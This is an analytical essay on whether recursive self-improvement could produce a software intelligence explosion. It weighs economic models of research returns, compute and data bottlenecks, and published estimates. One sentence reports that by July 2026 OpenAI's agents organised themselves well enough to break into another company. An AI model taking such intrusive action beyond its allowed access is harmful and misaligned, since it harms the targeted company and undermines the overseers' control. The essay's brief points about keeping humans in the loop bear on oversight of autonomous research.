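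The bottleneck also depends on what companies choose to do. Narayanan thinks keeping people involved is essential for staying in control of AI, and that regulators should concentrate on research that runs without human involvement. He welcomed a statement by OpenAI that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today" and should not happen until it is safe. Required approvals can slow even a very capable AI. In Luuk's simulations of digital research, a far more intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps needed slow authorisation. However, a company that feared losing to a rival could drop such approvals.

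Narayanan's argument therefore implies a delay, or a steady pace for as long as people remain involved, but no ceiling on ability. If a laboratory removed people from the whole research process and its models then improved at an increasing rate, that would refute most of his argument. He would still doubt that superintelligence would follow, because he thinks the remaining bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory, a view he has developed elsewhere as "AI as Normal Technology".

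### Research as one input among many

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with the aim of automating all work, expect AI to transform the economy. They told Patel in 2025 that economic growth could exceed 30% a year, but that "intelligence explosion" was the wrong way to think about the change. Besiroglu compared the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became far more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and growth came from the combination.

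Besiroglu also tried to estimate how much work was left. Over about a decade, the compute used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten factors of ten. AI had gained roughly one major new ability for every three factors of ten, first complex games, then language, then reasoning. He thought there was room for perhaps three or four more factors of ten before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that would bring about one more major ability. He suggested that AI might still lack several, such as staying coherent over long periods, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as people do.

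The estimate depends on how one counts abilities, and some of the examples are out of date. Erdil said in the same conversation that AI could not book a flight properly, but expected that to change by the end of the year. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were organising themselves well enough to break into another company.

Their argument against a software intelligence explosion has held up better. They argued that AI research depends on complementary inputs (ideas, chips, experiments and data), each of little use without the others. Erdil gave the example of an army with excellent leaders and only 100 soldiers. Besiroglu pointed out that AI software used to improve by about 30% a year, roughly in line with hardware, and sped up when developers began using much more compute. New methods tend to come from organisations with many chips, and some of the most important, including the transformer,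 were ways to use chips better.

Patel replied that the two trends might have risen together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had at first overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers guessed that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make a third of their usual progress. Erdil answered that a badly run laboratory can waste its chips, so either input can be the bottleneck. A researcher who loses most of her compute can also learn from other people's experiments. Nobody has seen what happens when an entire industry has enormous amounts of thought and a fixed stock of chips. Besiroglu fairly described the available data as "really quite poor", which weakens the case on both sides.

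Data is another reason they expect AI to spread widely first. LLMs learned from text that people across the economy had put on the internet over about thirty years, and companies already collect more data by asking users which of two answers they prefer. AI may need similarly broad use to learn new skills. Patel asked whether AI could instead build a city of robot factories in a desert. Erdil found that much more plausible than an explosion from software alone, but noted that the chip industry relies on materials and suppliers all over the world. The smallest group of industries that could sustain itself might be much smaller than the world economy but still much larger than a city. He also thought companies would have little reason to build such a city, since they would gain more by putting AI to work everywhere.

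Erdil and Besiroglu predict a delay followed by a broad acceleration, in which chips, factories and data grow along with software. They would have changed their minds if an AI could download an unfamiliar video game and finish it, or if OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $500 billion. A more direct test of their prediction would be whether software progress became many times faster at a company whose chip supply had barely changed.

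By their own logic, the case for a slow and broad transition also gets weaker the sooner AI matches people. Erdil expected at the time that AI would be able to do every remote job by around 2045. When Patel asked them to suppose that AGI arrived in 2027, Besiroglu put the chance of an explosion from software alone at "quite high", because getting that far with so little hardware would mean software progress was very powerful.

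### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether anyone has given a good enough argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI's general intelligence grows through recursive self-improvement until it is far beyond ours. He treats weaker claims about AI and economic growth separately and thinks they deserve serious consideration.

Thorstad mainly objects to the assumption that gains stay large over many generations. Chalmers made it explicit by assuming that a 10% increase in intelligence brings at least a 10% increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad thinks this is unlikely to hold for long. Like Chan and colleagues, he argues that ideas get harder to find and that slow stages hold back the whole process, and he adds that energy and materials are limited. He also argues that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest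 improvements in performance, as in chess. Because accelerating growth rarely lasts, he wants strong evidence before accepting that AI will sustain it.

Thorstad's chess example has the problem of scale described above. His point that ideas become harder to find is stronger, but progress can still speed up if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Human history also includes a few lasting accelerations, such as the ones Hanson cites, so another would be unusual but not unprecedented. The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. His critique was very effective against an argument that had hardly changed since 1965, but it has less force now that researchers can measure what AI contributes to AI research.

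His conclusion is compatible with a plateau, a steady climb or a burst of rapid progress that fades. Refuting it would require several successive generations of AI, not just a single jump in ability, with each generation speeding up the research by at least as much as the one before and without a matching increase in chips or staff.

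## Does each gain in AI research pay for the next?

Thorstad doubts that AI can keep making large gains over many generations. Economists can quantify that doubt, because they have long studied industries in which each improvement takes more research than the last. In their models, better software supplies more AI researchers but leaves them with harder problems. Progress speeds up if the added researchers more than make up for the added difficulty.

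### The standard model

Most studies of a software intelligence explosion use a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, apart from a constant *c* that sets the units, software improves at the rate

*dS*/*dt* = *c* × *R*^λ × *S*^(1 − β).

Here *S* is the level of the software, which researchers usually measure by how little compute it needs for a given result. *R* is research effort, roughly the number of researchers at work. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because they often duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *S*:

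growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^λ / *S*^β.

If β is 1, then each time the software doubles, the same researchers can improve it only half as fast in percentage terms.

Now suppose that research effort grows steadily and software improves by a constant percentage each year. *R*^λ and *S*^β must then grow in step. When effort doubles, *R*^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, and *S* has to double λ/β times for *S*^β to rise as much. That ratio is the returns to research effort:

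*r* = λ/β.

When research effort grows at a steady rate, yearly and cumulative effort double at the same pace. So an *r* of 1.5 means that each time cumulative effort doubles, software doubles one and a half times, or improves about 2.8-fold.

While people do the research, a high *r* does not make progress accelerate, because better software doesn't hire anyone. This changes once AI does all of the research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* becomes proportional to *S*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

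*S*^λ / *S*^β = *S*^(λ − β).

If *r* is above 1 (that is, if λ is larger than β), the growth rate rises as the software improves. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls. If *r* is exactly 1, software keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

With λ at 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. That factor is 0.79 for an *r* of 1.5 and 1.35 for an *r* of 0.7. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take this long:

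| Doubling | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2nd | 0.79 years | 1 year | 1.35 years |
| 5th | 0.40 years | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 10th | 6.5 weeks | 1 year | 14.5 years |
| 20th | 4.5 days | 1 year | about 280 years |

An *r* below 1 does not create a ceiling. In the last column, software keeps improving forever, and in the long run it becomes about five times better each time the elapsed time doubles.

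### What happens to the infinity

The doubling times in the first column add up to 1/(1 − 0.794), or about 4.85 years. The model therefore fits infinitely many doublings into less than five years, as in Chalmers's example, because in the model each improvement feeds back into research immediately. The fortieth doubling would take about an hour, which is barely enough time to test a new training method and too little to train a model with it.

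*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that progress no longer becomes infinite in a finite time if each cycle of improvement has a minimum length. But software that became twice as good every month would still improve 4,096-fold in a year.

The value of *r* must also fall eventually, as Chan and colleagues point out, because computation has physical limits. Even so, the total gain could be large. Suppose that *r* is 1.5 for the first ten doublings and then drops to 0.7. By the tenth doubling, software is improving ten times as fast as at the start. Growth then slows, but it takes nearly eight more doublings to return to its original pace, by which point software is more than 200,000 times as efficient as when it began.

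The size of a leap would also depend on how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates progress with a ceiling somewhere between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the starting level. In the simple model with *r* at 1.5, software would reach the lower ceiling after about 4.8 years and the higher one, which is ten billion times as high, less than three weeks later.

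### Estimates for AI research

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It compares the number of research papers in each field, a stand-in for research effort, with earlier estimates of how fast the software had become more efficient. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, so all three suggest acceleration. But the 90% ranges are wide, and those for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values below 1, at which progress would fade. The range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21.

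The ranges leave out some uncertainty that comes from problems in the data. One problem is that ideas cross between fields. Modern language models use residual connections, a design feature that owes a lot to work in computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work. No good year-by-year record of software quality exists either, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that it improved at a constant rate.

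They also tried a different measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. With steady growth, *r* is simply the growth rate of the software divided by that of the inputs. In natural logarithms, compute grew by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight, as its share of spending suggests, makes total input growth about 1.15. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1, or roughly threefold a year, and so

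*r* ≈ 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96.

Estimates for the same field can therefore be above or below 1, depending on whether one counts papers or a company's resources. OpenAI's resources probably grew faster than those of academic researchers, whose ideas it also used, so the true value may be higher than 0.96. But Ho and Whitfill show that if AI labour can only partly make up for a fixed supply of chips, all their estimates could shrink to a third, which would put them all below 1.

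Chan and colleagues give further reasons why estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. Researchers made these estimates using years when computing power was growing quickly, so the estimates are too high if software gains depended on that growth, as Besiroglu argues. But most of the estimates count only improvements to pretraining and leave out better reinforcement learning and tools, which would make them too low.

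### How Chan and colleagues get to a tenfold pace

Their estimate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half uses averages from Ho and Whitfill's three fields: 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as some recent estimates suggest it does now. A tenfold pace needs about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

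4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

The arithmetic is right, but a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the speedup should be less than twofold because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The estimates of *r* could still be sound, since *r* depends only on the ratio of λ to β. If *r* stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 44 months. So two people who agree on *r* can disagree by years about how soon the acceleration would become dramatic.

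With a slower starting pace, in which software doubles every 7.6 months (threefold annual growth), the 17 months become 29. The calculation also leaves out any immediate jump in speed when millions of AI researchers take over from thousands of people, which would shorten the time. It assumes that *r* stays constant, too. It is a reasonable illustration of what an *r* well above 1 would mean, but I would not use it as a forecast.

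### Ideas get harder to find in every field

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence for diminishing returns. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing by the same percentage every year. Instead, productivity fell sharply in almost every case the paper examines. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5% a year, and it fell at more than 85% of the companies sampled.

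Falling research productivity means only that β is above zero, which everyone in this debate assumes. It does not mean that *r* is below 1, although people often cite these findings against an intelligence explosion. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 6.8%. The ratio gives an *r* of about 5, far above any of the central estimates for AI. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar point in reply to the paper. After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense, and the growth in the number of researchers looks small by comparison.

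Doubling the number of transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers, so growth in chip density did not accelerate rapidly. With the same *r*, progress would have accelerated rapidly in a field where the product also did the research.

The figure for the American economy as a whole is much lower. From the 1930s to the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or about 4.3% a year, while productivity growth stayed roughly level or declined. For *r* to be above 1, productivity would have had to grow by more than 4.3% a year, and it never came close to that over the long run. Returns to research evidently vary a great deal between fields, so *r* for one technology can't be inferred from *r* for another. The figure for chips probably also overstates what AI researchers could achieve on their own, because Bloom and colleagues count spending on equipment as well as on people, and a software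 intelligence explosion would have to happen without more chips.

### More AI researchers, or AI that can do more

In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and splits AI progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

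Both efficiency and capability have to improve quickly for an explosion to happen. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the tasks with less and less computing power, but people still have to do the rest, which limits the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips provide a fixed amount of AI labour that is spread over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and in the long run the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

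For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth of software efficiency by the growth of staff at leading AI companies, both in natural logarithms:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

Each doubling of research effort would then make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to keep the loop going.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody publishes a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, which had doubled about every 131 days since 2023 on METR's tests. He then uses the lengths of METR's 96 tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before, so three doublings would leave about 6.5% of it. After removing the part of the trend that came from bigger training runs, Tadepalli gets an *r* of 3.45 for capability.

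That figure also depends on how much the unautomated tasks slow down the rest. Suppose people must still do a tenth of the tasks, and AI does unlimited work on the others. Research becomes ten times as productive under the strictest assumption, that no amount of one kind of work can make up for a lack of another, and more than 360 times as productive under Tadepalli's central assumption. Even under the strictest assumption, *r* for capability would be about 1.35.

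A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real research. Naam found a gap between test scores and results on OpenAI's own research tasks. The calculation uses only growth, so the gap matters only if the two horizons grow at different rates. If it keeps widening, 3.45 is too high.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only capability improved fast enough in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. It mostly reflects how little anyone knows about efficiency, where published estimates range from about 9% growth a year to more than threefold growth. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth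 of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. This suggests that the cost of running AI may matter more than what it can do, which is the usual focus of public discussion about self-improvement. But the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and it assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, however small. It also treats better work on a task as equivalent to cheaper work, so it doesn't separately account for an AI with much better research judgment than any human. Someone who expects superhuman judgment to cause an explosion could therefore accept all of Tadepalli's numbers without changing their view.

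### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. This loop can sustain itself even while people still do some of the research. In the model that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) present in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, progress accelerates on its own if the strengths of the three links multiply to more than 1.

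To measure ability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one scale. They estimate that algorithms 2.7 times as efficient add about 6.5 points. They set *r* to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each been roughly tripling every year. If *x* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point, the condition is

1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1,

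so each point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The best available evidence suggests the real figure is lower. The index rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. At 15% a point, research effort would have risen more than ninefold. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. That estimate is probably too high, and it still works out to only 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop could not yet sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

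Their conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% is an average over 16 points, so the recent rate could be higher. If productivity had doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last 5, it would have risen by about 15% a point over those last 5, which is roughly the threshold. The threshold also depends on *r*. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms and other software become ten times as efficient every year, not three. With the other numbers unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%.

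More capable AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a self-sustaining acceleration even when better algorithms alone cannot. It would be slower than foom, because people have to build the chips and data centres, and would look more like the broad acceleration that Erdil and Besiroglu expect.

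### Gains that do not spread

Everything so far treats AI's ability as a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues also consider what would happen if AI got rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. They separate *narrow* capabilities, which help with AI research, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. An AI company's algorithms could then improve faster and faster while its models got better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract at about the usual rate, so the explosion inside the company would look much more like a plateau to people outside it.

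Broad abilities will accelerate too only if improvements in algorithms keep carrying over to them. This could stop if, for example, AI ran short of data on work that is hard to simulate. Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely than a broad one in the near term, mainly in fields where a computer can check the results.

Even the narrow acceleration could be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 1,000 times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half. The first improvements help a great deal, but later ones help little because almost all of the remaining cost is in the process that AI cannot improve. Cunningham and colleagues call a brief acceleration like this a growth spurt.

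Some processes also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no one can make it more than twice as fast. This sort of code is easy to test, so AI is likely to improve it early. A new network design is harder to test, because the only sure way may be to train a large model with it. The gains that are easiest to measure may therefore come from the parts of AI research with the least room for improvement, so a few quarters of rapid progress would not be enough to show that *r* is above 1.

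Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress. An AI that was good only at raising scores on research tests might find a method that lets models learn from far less data, or keep learning while they work.

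## Compute, experiments and training time as limits

In the standard model, progress depends on the number of researchers, but AI research also needs experiments. Testing a new training method requires training models with it, and a fixed stock of chips can train only a limited number. If a company had 20 million AI researchers with ideas to test, most of them might spend their time waiting for chips.

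Researchers who lack the compute to run ten experiments could use the wait to think harder about which one to run, or to design a smaller one that settles the same question. How well this works determines how far a software intelligence explosion could go without new chips.

### How far thought can replace experiments

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). It is very high for two brands of petrol and zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are no use without right ones. More exactly, if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies increase the compute they use per worker by σ%.

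Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the standard formula to AI research. If *K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is research labour, human or AI, then effective research effort is

*F* = [γ*K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. When σ is exactly 1, the formula is undefined and *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ) replaces it.

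Suppose the weights are equal, *K* stays at 1 and *L* rises from 1 to 10. If σ is 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, and

*F* = 1 / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/10) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8.

More labour shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first at ½, so research effort can never more than double. With a higher elasticity it can grow much further:

| Labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
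|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times the effort | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times as much | just under 2 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

The last row is roughly what 20 million AI researchers would mean for a company that now employs a few thousand people.

Any elasticity (σ) below 1 limits research effort, but the limit can be very high. With equal weights it is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 2 for a σ of 0.5, 16 for 0.8 and 512 for 0.9. A company could therefore make dramatic progress before the shortage of chips stopped it. The debate over whether σ is above or below 1 is only about whether the acceleration could go on indefinitely.

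Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions under which progress accelerates for different values of σ. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually make up for the missing compute, and progress accelerates whenever *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1. So *r* would have to exceed 2 if labour and compute had equal weights, and 3 if compute had two-thirds of the weight. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are below 3. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have started an explosion by themselves.

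### Two answers from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and chip rental prices and training compute from the research group Epoch AI. They looked at how much each company's compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

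The first version of the calculation treats compute as a single pool and estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. The second assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs, or at least grow in proportion to them, and estimates σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace compute at all.

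An invented example shows how the same records can support both answers. Suppose wages stay level while compute becomes 20 times cheaper, and a company responds by using 60 times as much of it per researcher. It now spends three times as much on compute per researcher, which suggests that compute easily replaces labour. The implied σ is about 1.4. But suppose the company's largest training runs also grew 100-fold, and experiments had to grow in proportion. Each experiment then costs five times as much as before, and each researcher gets 40% fewer of them. That is a small cut for a fivefold price rise, so the implied σ is about 0.3.

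Both versions have serious problems. If the first were right, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but it lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. An alternative way of calculating compute prices also lowers the first estimate, to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the change moves σ from above 1 to below it. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still allow research effort to rise more than 300-fold.

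The second version depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which nobody outside the companies knows. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments each company could run never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the result badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Because the method relies on changes over time, an error in the ratio matters only if the true ratio changed, in which case the estimate of σ is unreliable.

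The data are so weak that we can learn little about the true value of σ from the two estimates. Comparing them is more useful for showing that we need to find out whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu use *x* for the number of small experiments that can be run on the compute of one full-size run, when each is reliable enough to replace a full-size run. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable enough, *x* is 1,000. A constant *x*, however large, does not change the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small tests, *x* would rise and the shortage of chips would matter less and less.

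More efficient training methods would not have the same effect. Eth and Davidson hope that better algorithms will relieve the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. In the second version, those algorithms also make the full-size model more powerful, so the experiments have to become more powerful too.

### Do small experiments predict large ones?

An earlier study estimated that better methods made language models about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of that gain. They took a small modern network, replaced its newer parts with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer parts improved efficiency by less than a factor of two each. The largest gain came from switching to the transformer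 from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one fragment after another. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Including published estimates for improvements they could not test brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained larger networks. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at a modest level of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one. They extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and estimate that switching to the transformer gave a gain of about 350-fold. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which gave developers a better way to divide compute between a larger network and more text, added a factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that they could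 reconstruct. However, their largest networks had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and small errors in the slopes would change the total considerably.

Much of what looks like progress in software may have come from having more chips. The transformer may have become more valuable each year partly because companies trained larger models with it. Measured rates of progress also depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a technique in which only part of the network works on each fragment of text. The efficiency advantage of these models grows by 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when they are compared with ordinary transformers.

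This matters for *r*, because researchers calculate it from the growth of software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues summarize Gundlach and colleagues' figures as about 1.5-fold growth a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Replacing the rate of roughly 3 with 1.5 in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI would lower *r* from 0.96 to about 0.35. That value is too low for a software explosion, because the company would still have all the chips it started with. It could use them to train a large model with a new design that works best at large scale, and would then get the design's full benefit.

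Finding such a design may be harder. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might look useless in small tests and prove valuable only in large models. The two big changes they studied give mixed evidence. The transformer was already clearly ahead in small networks, so small tests would have picked the right design but greatly understated its value. The scaling laws that developers used before Chinchilla were wrong partly because researchers had studied small networks, though they had also made avoidable mistakes, such as leaving out some of the parameters. In that case small experiments misled developers, who lost perhaps a factor of four in training efficiency by 2023.

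### Progress that comes from better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which may be a large omission. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) complains that forecasters count everything that growth in compute does not explain, including better data, as "algorithmic progress". Millidge claims that data accounts for "a large fraction (but certainly not all)" of this progress, which is weaker than the title suggests. The main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2, which has a nearly identical design but is far less capable. Millidge attributes most of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which its developers had filled with mathematics, code and questions resembling the tasks they cared about. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages.

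Millidge offered this as a judgment from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. A year later, Patel and Han (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using public designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At their largest compute budget, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Combining the newest data with the newest design made it about 15 times as efficient, well below the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains.

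The result supports Millidge for small models on easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Large models may be less sensitive to poor text because they have enough capacity to learn from all of it. Patel and Han also think that better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small-scale comparison cannot measure. They did not study reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains.

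The importance of data could make an intelligence explosion either easier or harder. Choosing which web pages to keep for training is digital work that AI could do in huge quantities, checking each choice by training a small model. Ryan Greenblatt made this point to Patel and Han, who agree that automation might speed up such progress a great deal. But there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a collection. Other kinds of data take people's time to produce, such as the worked answers that companies buy from doctors and scientists. Millidge took the need for so much of this data as a sign that models still lacked the learning ability AGI would require, which made a sudden jump to superintelligence seem less likely and the wait for AGI seem somewhat longer.

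### Training runs that last three months

Even a company with plenty of chips and good data has to wait while a model trains. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important of the slow processes in AI research, since a run can take three months or longer. If every improvement required training a new model from scratch, and each run used all the company's chips, the company could produce only about four generations a year.

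Developers can get around this limit by continuing to improve one model with further reinforcement learning, better tools or a better harness, without repeating its pretraining. More efficient methods also let them reach a given level of ability in less time. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far either approach can go.

Developers can also choose shorter training runs, and faster progress gives them a reason to. Suppose a company needs a new model in three months. It can train for all three, or spend two months improving its methods and train for one, using a third of the compute. If software efficiency triples every year, two months of research make training only about 1.2 times as efficient, so the three-month run is clearly better. If efficiency doubles every month, two months make it four times as efficient, which more than makes up for the lost compute. Three-month runs are therefore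 partly a result of today's pace of progress, and developers would probably shorten them in an intelligence explosion.

### The supply of text and feedback

The stock of human writing is growing more slowly than developers' demand for it. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, new internet text will be too scarce to support even the current pace of progress. Human demonstrations may not make up the shortfall, because people will struggle to produce useful examples for systems that outperform them.

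Reinforcement learning can work without human examples when results are quick to check, as in mathematics, programming and much of AI research. Biology often depends on slow and expensive experiments, so a shortage of data might slow medicine much more than it slows AI research.

Researchers disagree about how soon a shortage of text will become a serious limit. Patel and Han warn that most of the collections they tested were selections from the same archive of web pages, and that their study did not show whether text written by models can safely add to the supply. Cunningham and colleagues, however, mention an earlier finding that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from each piece of text, so the shortage may never become severe. That is in some tension with the finding that better text accounts for most of the gain in small models. The experiments needed to settle the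 question are straightforward but would have to use much larger models.

### What more chips would deliver on their own

Chip supply is growing quickly by the standards of other industries. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

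Leading AI developers have grown faster than the chip industry that supplies them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A company can grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it, but it can't do so indefinitely.

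Capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while general computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. The supply of AI labour is therefore growing faster than the supply of compute for experiments, even before counting improvements in the models. If σ is close to zero, much of that extra labour will add little to AI research.

If software gains stopped and training compute grew only as fast as the chip supply, at 2.5-fold a year, training compute would rise tenfold in two and a half years and nearly a hundredfold in five. Training compute now grows fivefold a year and software efficiency roughly threefold, which together raise effective compute about 15-fold a year. With chips alone, the same increase would take three years, so AI would keep improving, but at about a third of its recent pace.

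The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how much progress that would bring. By the conversion Cunningham and colleagues use, 2.5-fold growth in compute should add about 6 points. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. A year of growth in chips would therefore add slightly more than the gap between those two models, which came out about two months apart.

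Even that pace would depend on investors continuing to pay for it. Besiroglu saw room for another 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase, which would take about 7.5 to 10 years at 2.5-fold a year. After that, growth in compute would depend on economic growth and on how much cheaper each operation became.

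## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

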